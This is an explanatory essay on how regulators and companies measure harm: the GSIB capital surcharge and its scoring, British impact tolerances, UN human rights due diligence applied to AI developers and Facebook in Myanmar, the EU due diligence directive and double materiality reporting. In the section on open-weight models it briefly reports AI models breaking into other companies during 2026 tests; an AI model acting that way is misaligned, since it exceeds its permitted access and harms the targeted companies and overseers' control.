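The Federal Reserve's 2015 paper *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* concludes that large banks have too little incentive to guard against their own failure. (GSIB stands for global systemically important bank.) The prospect of a rescue weakens that incentive further, because lenders who expect the government to save a bank charge it less for taking risks. The paper also concludes that supervisors before the crisis had concentrated too much on risks to individual firms.

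### Scoring the damage

The surcharge depends on a score. Under the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, this score measures the impact of a bank's failure and ignores how likely the failure is. The Committee collects data from the 75 largest banks in the world and a few others, then works out each bank's share of the total on 13 indicators. These fall into five categories, each worth 20 percent of the score. A hypothetical bank might score as follows:

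| Category | Indicators and weights | Bank's share of the total | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | 4% | 80 |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims, foreign liabilities (10% each) | 3% | 60 |
| Links to other financial firms | Claims on them, debts to them, securities the bank has issued (6.67% each) | 3% | 60 |
| Services that are hard to replace | Payments, assets held for clients (6.67% each); underwriting, trading volume (3.33% each) | 6%, capped at 5% | 100 |
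| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) | 3.5% | 70 |
| Total | | | 370 |

Banks that score 130 or more normally go on the list, and the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* sorts them into buckets 100 points wide. The lowest bucket requires extra common equity (shareholders' money) worth 1 percent of risk-weighted assets. The next three require 1.5, 2 and 2.5 percent. At 530 points the requirement jumps to 3.5 percent, to discourage banks from becoming that important. The bank in the table is in the third bucket, so if it has €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it needs an extra €20 billion of equity. A bank that falls short must limit its dividends and agree on a plan to rebuild its capital.

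The November 2026 list has 29 banks, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). JPMorgan Chase is alone in the fourth bucket, and the fifth is empty.

The indicators are proxies for harms such as lost jobs and output, and they are crude in places. The Committee capped the score for hard-to-replace services because that category was affecting some banks' overall scores more than intended. As a result, a bank already at the cap could take over more of the world's payments without raising its score in that category. Every indicator is also a share, so if all the banks in the sample doubled in size together, no score would change.

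### Ten times the damage, a tenth of the probability

To turn a score into an amount of capital, supervisors use what the Federal Reserve calls the expected impact framework. Let *k* be a bank's capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, *p*(*k*) the probability that it fails in a given year, and *H* the damage its failure would do to the financial system and the economy. Let *k*₀ and *H*₀ be the same quantities for a reference bank, which is large but not important enough to need a surcharge. The supervisor chooses *k* so that

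*p*(*k*)*H* = *p*(*k*₀)*H*₀.

Suppose the reference bank has a 1 percent chance of failing each year and would do $100 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion a year. A bank that would do $1 trillion of damage is allowed the same expected damage, so it must bring its chance of failing down to 0.1 percent. Britain's limit line for industrial accidents has the same slope.

How much capital would that take? Federal Reserve staff plotted the yearly returns of the 50 largest American bank holding companies from 1987 to 2014. On the curve they fitted, a bank loses at least 4.4 percent of its risk-weighted assets in one year out of 100, and at least 9.4 percent in one year out of 1,000. Moving from the first probability to the second therefore takes about 5 percentage points more capital. In general,

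extra capital = 2.18 × ln(*H*/*H*₀),

in percentage points. Twice the damage requires about 1.5 points, and ten times the damage about 5.0.

The formula uses only the ratio of the two harms, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a banking crisis. If one bank's score is twice another's, the Federal Reserve assumes that the first bank's failure would do twice as much damage. Fed staff suspected the true ratio was higher, partly because a bigger fire sale pushes prices down further. If they were right, the surcharges are too low.

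*H* also has no upper limit, unlike the damages that a judgment-proof firm can pay. Because a capital requirement applies before a bank fails, it can reflect a trillion dollars of damage even if the bank could pay only a small part of that. The extra capital makes it less likely that outsiders will be harmed, but it does not compensate them if they are.

### Which bank is the reference?

The answer depends heavily on the reference bank, and the law left the Federal Reserve some choice. Its paper compared four options, here applied to JPMorgan's estimated score of 473 at the time:

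| Reference bank | Its score | Surcharge for JPMorgan |
|---|---|---|
| A bank with $50 billion in assets | 3 | 9.6% to 12.4% |
| A bank with $250 billion in assets | 23 | 5.7% to 7.4% |
| The highest-scoring US bank not on the list | 51 | 4.2% to 5.5% |
| A hypothetical bank at the cut-off | 130 | 2.5% to 3.2% |

The ranges reflect only statistical uncertainty about the fitted curve. The Federal Reserve chose the cut-off, partly to match the international standard. That choice makes JPMorgan's expected damage equal to that of a bank just small enough to avoid the surcharge, but it doesn't show that the public should tolerate that much damage. British safety regulators had at least stated a number of deaths and a frequency, which people could argue about directly.

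American banks also calculate a second score and hold whichever surcharge is larger. The second method drops the measure of how hard a bank's services are to replace and adds one for short-term wholesale funding, the kind of borrowing that Lehman could not renew. It usually gives a higher figure. *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed’s G-Sib scoring* (Migliorato, 2025) reports that JPMorgan's American surcharge was double the Basel one. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) found that by December 2026 the gap between the two surcharges was the widest on record, with six US banks facing higher requirements at home.

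Part of the gap comes from economic growth. The second method mostly multiplies dollar amounts by fixed coefficients, so inflation alone can raise a score. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the eight American banks' scores rose 18 percent in total under this method and fell 3 percent under the Basel-style one. The Federal Reserve's March proposal, *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), would divide most of the coefficients by 1.2 and then adjust them every year for growth in the American economy. In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, written for a trade group of the largest US banks, Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026) argue that this would only partly correct the problem.

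Adjusting for inflation seems hard to object to, but adjusting for real growth is more debatable because it treats harm as a share of the economy. If an economy and its largest bank both doubled in size, the bank's score would stay the same, even though its failure might put twice as many people out of work. By contrast, Britain's limits on accidental deaths did not rise with the population.

The banks also disagree with each other. The current American score divides a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets, and the proposal would count the absolute amount instead. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support the change, while JPMorgan and Bank of America have raised concerns. An absolute measure tends to raise the scores of the biggest banks, while a ratio tends to raise those of smaller banks that rely heavily on such funding. EconoTimes'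 *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported on December 1 that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize its changes.

### Did the surcharge change what banks do?

The surcharge could make the economy safer in two ways. More capital makes each bank less likely to fail, and the cost of that capital gives banks a reason to become less important to the financial system. There is little evidence of the second effect. *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk* (Migueis and Peirce, 2025) found some changes in banks' activities, but most were weak and did not hold up under different methods. The Federal Reserve had always treated this incentive as a secondary reason for the surcharge, so the result doesn't show that the policy failed.

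Banks can also lower their scores without becoming safer. Many of the American indicators use figures from December 31. A bank heading for a score of 435 could wind down some derivatives in December, report 425 and rebuild the positions in January. If the bank had €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, dropping a bucket would reduce its required equity by €5 billion under the Basel scale. The Federal Reserve's proposal would replace several of the year-end figures with averages over the year to reduce the incentive for such temporary adjustments.

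When Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, it was in the lowest surcharge bucket on the list of global systemically important banks. Its common equity was about 14 percent of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022, well above what it needed. Clients withdrew their money anyway, and the Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS. The surcharge formula assumes that a bank fails when losses use up its capital, but Credit Suisse failed because people stopped trusting it, and supervisors had apparently underestimated the probability of that failure. In the same month, American authorities protected all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, citing systemic risk, although the bank was far too small for the surcharge. Supervisors had apparently underestimated the harm its failure could cause.

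### Impact tolerances in Britain

Extra capital does little for customers whose bank is solvent but cannot make payments. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customer records to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Service did not fully return to normal until December. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, and regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022.

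In 2021, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published rules on operational resilience that took effect in March 2022. Firms must first identify their important business services, which don't include internal functions such as the firm's own payroll. A service to outside clients, such as sending payments or paying insurance claims, counts as important if its disruption could cause clients intolerable harm or threaten the financial system or the orderly working of markets.

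For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the maximum disruption it considers tolerable given those harms. The tolerance must include a length of time and may include other measures, such as the number of clients affected. The FCA distinguishes inconvenience, such as queuing at a branch, from intolerable harm, which clients may not recover from, such as a house purchase that collapses because the money never arrived. The PRA also counts harm to the firm's own soundness and, for larger firms, to the stability of the financial system.

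The FCA's guidance lists the firm's financial loss and damaged reputation as factors to consider, but only where they could harm clients or markets. An ordinary severity scale, by contrast, counts clients' losses when they cost the firm money.

Firms then map the people, technology, buildings, data and suppliers behind each service and test the service against severe but plausible scenarios, such as a cyberattack or the loss of a data center. They had until March 31, 2025, to make sure they could stay within their tolerances in such scenarios. The board must approve a written self-assessment, which regulators can demand to see.

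### One payment outage under two limits

Suppose a bank's payment system breaks down on a Friday when many customers expect their wages, and stays down for three days. The bank spends £8 million on repairs and compensation. Its staff expect an outage like this once in 20 years, so such outages cost the bank £400,000 a year on average. A backup system that would restore payments within hours costs £3 million a year.

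| | Risk appetite | Impact tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | What the bank can afford to lose | Harm to clients and markets |
| Limit (hypothetical) | £20 million a year in technology losses | 24 hours without payments |
| Role of likelihood | A rarer outage matters less | The test assumes that the outage has happened |
| Three-day outage | £8 million, within the limit | 72 hours, three times the limit |
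| Backup system | Not worth buying | Necessary, unless something cheaper works |

By contrast, a theft of £50 million from the bank's own funds would exceed the risk appetite without breaching the impact tolerance, because customers could still make payments.

Real outages can also cost a large bank little. Barclays had a serious one that began on January 31, 2025, which was payday for many people and the deadline for tax returns. The bank told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it expected to pay £5 million to £7.5 million in compensation for distress and inconvenience, compared with its 2024 profit before tax of £8.1 billion. That compensation would rate a 2 out of 5 on the earlier scale based on shares of profit.

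### Who judges the harm

British banks set their own impact tolerances, so one bank could choose 12 hours and another three days for the same service. Regulators can challenge a tolerance that is too long, but a longer one lets a bank spend less on backups. Outages have continued since the deadline, and because the rules don't require banks to publish their tolerances, customers cannot tell whether a particular outage exceeded the bank's limit.

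The harm that counts is also narrower than the harm to society. The three-day outage might prevent customers from paying a bakery that has its account at another bank. The bakery isn't a client of the bank with the outage, so its losses may count only if the disruption spreads far enough to threaten markets or the financial system. The surcharge is supposed to reflect damage to the whole economy, so it covers more people, but its indicators can't be used to identify who would bear that damage.

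For the surcharge, supervisors estimated the relative harm, set the acceptable level by choosing a reference bank, and can restrict the dividends of a bank that holds too little capital. A bank would have to raise the capital even if its managers disagreed with these decisions and left the harm out of their own risk register. British regulators defined which harms count and can penalize a firm that breaks the rules, but they left much of the estimating to the firm.

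Supervisors could do this because banks cannot operate without authorization and already had to report detailed figures. The Federal Reserve also had nearly 28 years of returns from large banks to use in estimating the probability of failure. Even so, Federal Reserve staff warned that every available method of setting the surcharge was highly sensitive to its assumptions.

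## Human rights due diligence and risk to people (from 2011)

Few companies outside banking have a regulator as powerful as a bank supervisor. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) apply to all companies, whatever their size, industry or country, but create no new legal obligations. John Ruggie developed them over six years as a UN special representative, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011.

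Under the principles, companies should avoid infringing people's human rights and should address any harm to those rights in which they are involved. The rights include life, health, privacy, fair working conditions and taking part in public life. A company meets this responsibility mainly through human rights due diligence, a continuing process with four steps:

1. Assess actual and potential harms to people's rights. An AI company about to launch a chatbot in a country with ethnic tensions might ask minority groups there what they fear from it.
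2. Act on the findings. Somebody with enough authority and budget might hire reviewers who speak the local languages, or delay the launch.
3. Track whether the response works, partly by going back to the people affected.
4. Communicate what the company has done. If the risks are severe, it should report on them formally.

These steps resemble the ERM cycle, but staff rate the risks to rights-holders, the workers, customers or outsiders whose human rights the company may affect. The commentary to Principle 17 lets a company run the process inside its ERM system, provided the process goes "beyond simply identifying and managing material risks to the company itself" and covers risks to rights-holders. A company that followed this would record a death in the blackout even if the death cost it nothing.

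A company's size matters less under the principles than on a severity scale based on profits. The UN's human rights office gives an example in its guide to the principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), of a firm with fewer than ten staff that trades minerals from a conflict zone. Such a firm has a very high human rights risk, and its precautions should reflect that.

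### Severity before likelihood

Severity has three parts. Scale is how grave the harm is for each victim, scope is how many people it affects, and irremediability is the degree to which victims cannot be restored to their earlier position or an equivalent one. Money counts as a remedy only to the extent that it can restore them, so it can remedy the theft of a car but not the death of a parent. A harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone.

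A company should address all its harms, but if it can't do so at once, it should start with the most severe and those that delay would make irreversible. This differs from the usual practice of multiplying severity by likelihood. If *S* is a harm's severity and *p* its likelihood, multiplication puts harm 1 ahead of harm 2 when

*p*₁*S*₁ > *p*₂*S*₂,

whereas the UN's approach normally puts it ahead when

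*S*₁ > *S*₂.

Suppose a phone company finds two faults in its software. One will almost certainly lock 50,000 customers out of their accounts for a day. The other could reveal the addresses of 40 people who are hiding from violent former partners, though the company's engineers think a leak is unlikely.

| | Locked accounts | Leaked addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Inconvenience | Possible assault or murder |
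| Scope | 50,000 people | 40 people |
| Remedy | Restore access and refund a day's fee | None for a death |
| Severity, 1 to 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Severity × likelihood | 10 | 5 |
| Rank if multiplied | First | Second |
| Rank by severity | Second | First |

According to the United Nations, whether a company may delay addressing a possible harm depends largely on whether the harm could be remedied. If the company fixes the locked accounts a week late, it can still make up for the delay, but it may not be able to do so for the leak. There is also a practical reason to rely less on likelihood, which is that the company usually makes the estimate itself and a low one saves it money.

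Taken literally, the rule would put a one-in-a-billion murder ahead of a near-certain injury. The UN's guide is somewhat less strict, since it allows that probability may help set the order in some circumstances, though a low probability "alone" can't justify giving a severe harm less priority. Practitioners also tend to consider likelihood. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025), which proposes ways to measure the risks of a model's outputs, adds it to scale, scope and remediability.

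The order also doesn't determine how much to spend on each harm. The guide rejects deciding this by comparing what prevention would cost the company with what it would pay if somebody held it to account. Many people wrongly believe Ford made that calculation about the Pinto.

### Cause, contribute or directly linked

How a company should respond to a harm depends on how it is involved. A restaurant that turns away customers because of their race causes the harm. An internet company that hands user data to a government, which then prosecutes dissidents, contributes to the harm. A clothing retailer is directly linked to child labour, without causing or contributing to it, if its supplier breaches their contract by passing embroidery on to children working at home.

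A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help provide a remedy. One that is only directly linked to the harm should use whatever influence it has over those responsible, but has no duty to provide a remedy.

Suppose the criminals in the blackout example used a coding assistant that another company, the deployer, had built on the developer's model.

| Who | Conduct | Involvement | Expected response |
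|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Attacked the grid | Caused the harm | Mostly a matter for the police and courts |
| Deployer | Dropped checks on new users to speed up sales | Contributed | Restore the checks and help with a remedy |
| Developer, if careful | Tested for such misuse and blocked the known methods | Directly linked | Press the deployer to restore its checks |
| Developer, if careless | Released the model although tests showed it would help attackers | Contributed | Fix or withdraw the model and help with a remedy |

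The distinction between the careful and careless developer comes from *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) by BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a nonprofit consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The assessment treats the degrees of involvement as a spectrum and places each company according to its safeguards and how foreseeable the harm was. *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use*, from the UN's B-Tech project on technology companies, likewise accepts that a company can contribute to harm that others do with its product.

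This gives developers a reason to take care, much as a negligence rule does, because a careful company owes no remedy. But the developer's care doesn't help the families of the people who died, who are unlikely to collect anything from a criminal gang. The result also depends on who decides whether the safeguards were adequate. A developer could hardly claim to be surprised by the attempt, since BSR considers it certain that bad actors will try to exploit these products.

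Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to fit into this framework. BSR counts users among a company's business relationships, but a developer may not know who has downloaded its model and can't close their accounts. The developer therefore has very little leverage after release, so the decision to release matters more. When no one is misusing the model, as when AI models broke into other companies during tests in 2026, the developer is much closer to causing any resulting harm.

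### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. By then many people in Myanmar got their online news mainly through Facebook. About 20 million of the country's 50 million inhabitants used it, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). A UN fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that soldiers and security forces had committed serious crimes under international law, and its report prominently discussed the spread of anti-Rohingya hatred on Facebook.

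Facebook paid BSR to assess the company's effects on human rights in Myanmar. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) is based on work between May and September of that year and uses a method derived from the Guiding Principles. BSR kept editorial control, and Facebook published the full report of about 60 pages on November 5.

BSR's main finding was that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to stir up division and incite violence offline. Warofka (2018), in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, accepted this on the company's behalf and said BSR thought Facebook was now taking the right corrective steps. BSR also acknowledged that nobody fully understood how posts on Facebook had affected the violence.

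The assessment did lead to some changes. BSR recommended a formal human rights policy, and Facebook adopted one in 2021. Facebook (2018) also reported in a later update that it had begun giving UN investigators data it preserved in 2018, which may help convict some of those responsible.

But BSR started work nine months after the killings began. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should assess the risks before it enters a market and again when social tensions rise. Activists had been warning Facebook about hate speech in Myanmar for years. Reuters reported in 2018 that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese, a shortage that ordinary due diligence might have caught.

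Facebook also chose its own assessor. A critic in Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the assessor's report "anodyne" and argued that journalists had mistaken it for a confession, perhaps because of the note Facebook published with it.

The victims received little. Under BSR's later test, a company probably contributed to a harm, and should help provide a remedy, if the harm was foreseeable and the company's safeguards were inadequate. Rohingya refugee groups asked Facebook to fund a $1 million education project in the camps in Bangladesh. The company refused in 2021, saying that it did not directly engage in philanthropy, and the Guiding Principles gave the refugees no way to appeal.

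### Assessments of AI and evidence on practice

BSR says few human rights assessments of AI have been published in full, though Microsoft has released one of its cloud and AI business. BSR has done more than 120 assessments for technology companies, including several unpublished ones of generative AI products. Outsiders can't tell whether those unpublished assessments identified serious dangers or changed any decision to release a model.

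BSR's public assessment covers everyone from data suppliers to individual users. It lists, as one risk to life and bodily safety, an AI system in a utility's control room that misreads an operator's request and cuts off the power. BSR warns companies not to use a product's benefits as an excuse to ignore its risks. When two rights conflict, it recommends restricting one only as far as necessary to protect the other. For example, a developer might block detailed instructions for making a weapon but still let students ask how the chemistry works.

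In February 2026 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* for companies that develop, use or invest in AI. In *What Companies Need to Know About the OECD's New Guidance*, Bradley (2026) describes its six voluntary steps: policy commitments, the UN's four steps, and then remedies. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch says it is disappointed that the text leaves out many risks to people and the environment, but still considers the guidance useful. OECD Watch represents civil society organizations, which had pressed for two years for stronger wording.

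The best evidence on what companies do comes from outside AI. The nonprofit Corporate Human Rights Benchmark scores large companies on what they publish. In 2020, it scored roughly 200 companies in agriculture, clothing, mining and energy, and technology hardware. Nearly half got zero on every measure of due diligence, nine years after the UN endorsed the principles. Some may have done more than they disclosed, but a German government survey the same year asked companies directly and found that only 13 to 17 percent of those with more than 500 employees were doing what the government expected.

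A high score for human rights due diligence doesn't prove much, because a company can publish a good policy, train its staff and hire an assessor without changing what it sells. Critics call this paper compliance. A better test would be whether the company has ever delayed or dropped something profitable because of an assessment, but companies rarely disclose such decisions.

### The EU due diligence directive

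Weak results under voluntary rules encouraged governments to legislate. France passed a due diligence law in 2017 and Germany in 2021. The EU followed in June 2024 with the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which requires large companies to identify and address harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations and much of their supply chains.

The EU began to cut the law back soon after passing it. According to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026), the European Commission proposed changes on February 26, 2025, as part of a package that also reduced sustainability reporting, and EU governments adopted the final text on February 24, 2026. ESG Today's *EU States Give Final Approval to Omnibus Package* reports that the final cuts went much further than the Commission's proposal, which would have kept the threshold of 1,000 employees.

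| | 2024 directive | After the 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | Over €450 million in EU turnover | Over €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | July 26, 2028 |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | From July 2029 |
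| Fines | Maximum of at least 5% of worldwide turnover | Maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Victims' right to damages | EU-wide rule | Left to national law |

Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* sets out the two delays and the new thresholds, and DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* adds that some companies with franchising or licensing arrangements also fall under the directive. *US wants EU CSDDD to apply only to EU firms* (Abdulla, 2026) reports that the United States is pressing the EU to exempt American companies.

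The change to damages hurt victims most, since fines go to governments. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, urges member states to let victims sue anyway. In Luxembourg, campaigners say that people harmed along a company's supply chain still face major obstacles to suing a European parent company (woxx, *« Il faut assurer l’effectivité de la directive »*, 2026). A legal analysis the campaigners commissioned found that national law was too weak to guarantee civil liability.

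The thresholds suit AI poorly because they ignore how dangerous a developer's models are. They exclude a European developer with 2,000 employees but include an American one with enough European sales. Even a company the directive covers may have few duties over misuse, because the directive, as adopted in 2024, covers business partners who distribute, transport or store a company's products on its behalf, but not what customers later do with them. A lawyer could argue that releasing an unsafe model is part of a developer's own operations, but no court will test this for years.

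### Harm with no identifiable victim

The Guiding Principles grew out of cases where the victims were easy to find, such as workers in a factory or villagers beside a mine. The United Nations defines a harmful impact as one that reduces "the ability of an individual" to enjoy human rights, and the purpose of an assessment is to understand "specific impacts on specific people". If a developer's model might help someone start a pandemic, everyone is a potential victim, and the developer can't consult everyone.

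This objection is partly wrong. A company doesn't have to know the victims' names in advance, and the UN's definition of scope includes people who will suffer later from environmental damage. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that can't consult those affected can turn to independent experts. A pandemic would violate the right to life of a huge number of people, so it would rank at the top for scale, scope and irremediability. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), which deals with catastrophic AI risks, relies heavily on the Guiding Principles and also includes questions for developers about how a system could affect decent work and democratic participation.

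This approach also covers catastrophes that a severity scale based on the firm's losses would miss. A disaster that killed thousands would be the first priority even if nobody ever traced it to the developer, while a fire that destroyed the developer's data center but hurt nobody would not be a human rights risk.

Human extinction is harder to fit into human rights due diligence. The deaths of everyone now alive would count as harms, but people who would never be born have no clear standing as rights-holders. Some philosophers think the loss of all future generations would be the worst part of extinction.

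The principles also set no limits like the British ones on accidental deaths. A company judges the severity of each harm relative to its other harms, because severity is "not an absolute concept", in the UN's words. A developer can use this comparison to decide which danger to work on first, but not to decide whether the remaining danger is low enough to release the model.

Ranking by severity also becomes less useful when every danger on the list is catastrophic. Suppose a developer has time to remove only one of two risks before release: a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, or a 1 in 10 chance of killing 100,000. Ranking by severity puts the million-death risk first, but removing it would prevent 1,000 deaths on average, while removing the other would prevent 10,000.

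## Double materiality in EU sustainability reporting (from 2014)

Under the UN's principles, companies should report formally on severe human rights risks, but they are not legally required to. The European Union requires large companies to report their significant harms to people and the environment, even if those harms will never cost the companies anything.

Accountants use materiality to decide what belongs in a report. Financial materiality depends on whether a matter could affect the company's finances enough to concern its investors. Impact materiality depends on whether the company's effects on people or the environment are significant in themselves. Under the EU's rule of double materiality, a matter is reportable if it is material in either sense.

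### From a phrase to a legal duty

The double materiality rule grew out of the wording of the European Union's *Directive 2014/95/EU* (2014). The directive applied to listed companies, banks, insurers and other "public-interest" companies with more than 500 employees. They had to publish the social and environmental information readers needed to understand the company's "development, performance, position and impact of its activity". Investors already wanted to know about the first three, but the impact of a company's activity could include harm to people who owned no shares in it.

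This was a light duty. A company with no human rights policy, for example, only had to explain why, and auditors only had to check that the statement existed, unless national law required more.

The Commission named the idea in its voluntary guidelines on climate reporting, published in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information and Notices* (2019). It wrote that the 2014 directive had "a double materiality perspective". It expected investors to care most about the financial side, and citizens, employees and communities to care most about the company's impacts. It contrasted this perspective with the widely used recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, which covered only financial materiality.

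The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2464* (2022), better known as the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), replaced them with a detailed legal duty. Companies must follow the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which the Commission adopts on the advice of EFRAG, a nonprofit association. The first companies applied the ESRS to the 2024 financial year.

### Assessing a cement maker

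Under the current version of the general standard, EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), a hypothetical cement maker with an annual profit of €400 million would start by studying its activities, its business partners and the people it affects. Its staff would then list its impacts, including those that arise through suppliers and products, followed by any risks and opportunities for the company itself.

Next, the company assesses each impact. It judges a harm that is already happening by its severity, using the same three factors as the UN principles (scale, scope and whether the harm can be undone). For a harm that might happen, it also considers likelihood, although severity takes precedence for harms to human rights. It then assesses each financial risk by its likelihood and its possible effect on matters such as profit, cash flow and the cost of borrowing. The company reports whatever passes either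 test.

| Matter | Harm to people or nature | Effect on the company | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides from the kilns | €20 million a year in illness and early deaths | Under €100,000 a year | Impact test only |
| Carbon dioxide from the kilns | High | High, because it must buy more emission permits as the EU phases out free ones | Both |
| Drought on the river its barges use | None caused by the company | €30 million in a bad year | Financial test only |
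| Office paper | Trivial | Trivial | Neither |

The company will probably never pay for its nitrogen oxide pollution. Its permit allows the emissions, so it owes no fine. Researchers can show that the pollution makes people across the region ill, but nobody can prove which patients would otherwise have been healthy, so a lawsuit would probably fail. Builders buy the cement for its price and quality. The pollution would get the lowest rating on a severity scale based on profit, but the ESRS require the company to disclose it.

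The table gives the harm in euros for comparison, but the standard doesn't require a monetary value. Staff therefore don't have to convert the harm into an effect on the company, though they would under the COSO guidance.

Some of the rules make it harder to play down a harm. The cement maker can't offset the damage from its kilns with the good its hospital donations do. It can take credit for a filter only if the filter is already in place and can reasonably be assumed to work. But the company chooses its own thresholds, and it may judge a whole topic from its general business model without examining each impact. Two companies in the same town might therefore reach different conclusions about whether €20 million of harm is material.

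### The case for writing only for investors

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which belongs to the same foundation as the board that writes international accounting standards, chose the financial test alone. Under the standards it published in 2023, a company reports the sustainability risks and opportunities that could affect its prospects, and includes information if it could influence investors and lenders. The cement maker would report the drought and its carbon permits, but could leave out the nitrogen oxides.

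Investors have to decide whether to put money into the company and on what terms, so managers and auditors can test every item against that decision. The readers of an ESRS report also include trade unions, business partners and campaigners, who want different things. A union may want accident rates by factory, while a conservation group may want a map of nesting sites. Under EFRAG's standard, companies should consider what groups of readers need without trying to satisfy every individual, which still leaves much room for disagreement about what to report.

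Figures in money also make companies easier to compare. An investor can compare two companies directly if drought could cost one €30 million and the other €60 million. Two companies that rate their pollution 4 out of 5 may mean different things by it, and there is no obvious way to add that rating to one for child labor. A multinational would also prefer to write one report for investors everywhere than a different one for each region.

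The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) cites EFRAG's estimate that its draft simplification of the ESRS would save companies €3.7 billion in reporting costs between 2027 and 2031, about 34 percent of the total. This implies total costs of roughly €11 billion under the old standards and €7 billion under the draft. Both figures include financial as well as impact reporting, so they don't show how much companies would save by adopting the ISSB's test.

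The most ambitious argument for the ISSB's approach is that a company's serious impacts on society eventually affect its own finances. Asbestos makers sold a legal product for decades before victims' claims bankrupted many of them. Governments now tax pollution they once ignored. The Commission itself predicted in 2019 that companies' effects on the climate would increasingly become financial risks and opportunities. If this is generally true, investors who look far enough ahead will learn of most serious harms anyway. Environmental agencies can collect data on the rest directly from factories, as many already do.

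But some harms never become financial, and others do so too late to interest an investor. The nitrogen oxides would cost the cement maker €20 million a year only if a government taxed them fully or a court accepted statistical evidence of illness. Even if investors knew for certain that this would happen in 30 years, a €20 million bill due then would be worth only about €2 million today at a discount rate of 8 percent. Over those 30 years the kilns would do another €600 million of harm, and probably nobody would ever charge the company for it.

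### Carbon damages as a share of profit

Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure Would Reveal Corporate Carbon Damages*, put a price on one harm that companies mostly do to outsiders. They used data on about 15,000 listed companies around the world. For each one, they multiplied its direct greenhouse gas emissions by the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does through floods, heat, failed crops and so on. They then compared the result with the company's operating profit:

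carbon damages as a share of profit = (tons emitted × $190) / operating profit.

A manufacturer that earns $400 million and emits a million tons a year does $190 million of damage, or 47.5 percent of its profit.

*What might disclosure rules reveal about corporate carbon damages?* (2025), the researchers' later summary, reports that these damages average about 44 percent of operating profits worldwide, or 3.1 percent of revenue. For Russian companies, the average was 130 percent of operating profits. Utilities, materials, energy and transportation accounted for 89 percent of the total damage. The median company's damage was much lower, at 3.6 percent of profit, according to the University of Mannheim (2023), where Breuer works. A report written for investors might therefore omit little climate damage at most companies but a great deal at some power companies.

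The average depends heavily on the price assigned to a ton of emissions. US environmental regulators adopted the $190 figure in 2022, but the researchers also tried $51, an earlier official value, and $250. Scaling the 44 percent in proportion gives about 12 percent at $51 and 58 percent at $250. The emissions data are also uncertain, because most companies published none and a data company, S&P Trucost, had to estimate most of the figures.

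The figures also don't measure how much damage companies escape paying for. European power stations generally have to buy permits for their carbon, whereas cement works have received most of theirs free, and these free permits will be phased out between 2026 and 2034. On the other hand, the study leaves out emissions from the electricity a company buys and from customers' use of its products, so an oil company's total excludes emissions from burning the petrol it sells. Greenstone and colleagues did not try to divide responsibility for the damage between companies and their customers.

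Paul Romer, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, told the Associated Press (2023) that the estimates were useful but that people should read them without an urge to punish. When he moved from New York to Boston, the moving company's emissions counted as corporate damage, but the emissions from taking some of the books himself did not. He said that if the figures put the moving company out of business, he would drive everything himself and total emissions would not change.

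Carbon emissions are also among the easiest harms to price this way, because a ton does the same damage wherever it comes from and governments have spent years estimating that damage. No comparable price exists for a 1 in 1,000 chance that criminals use an AI model to shut down a power grid.

### A report without a limit

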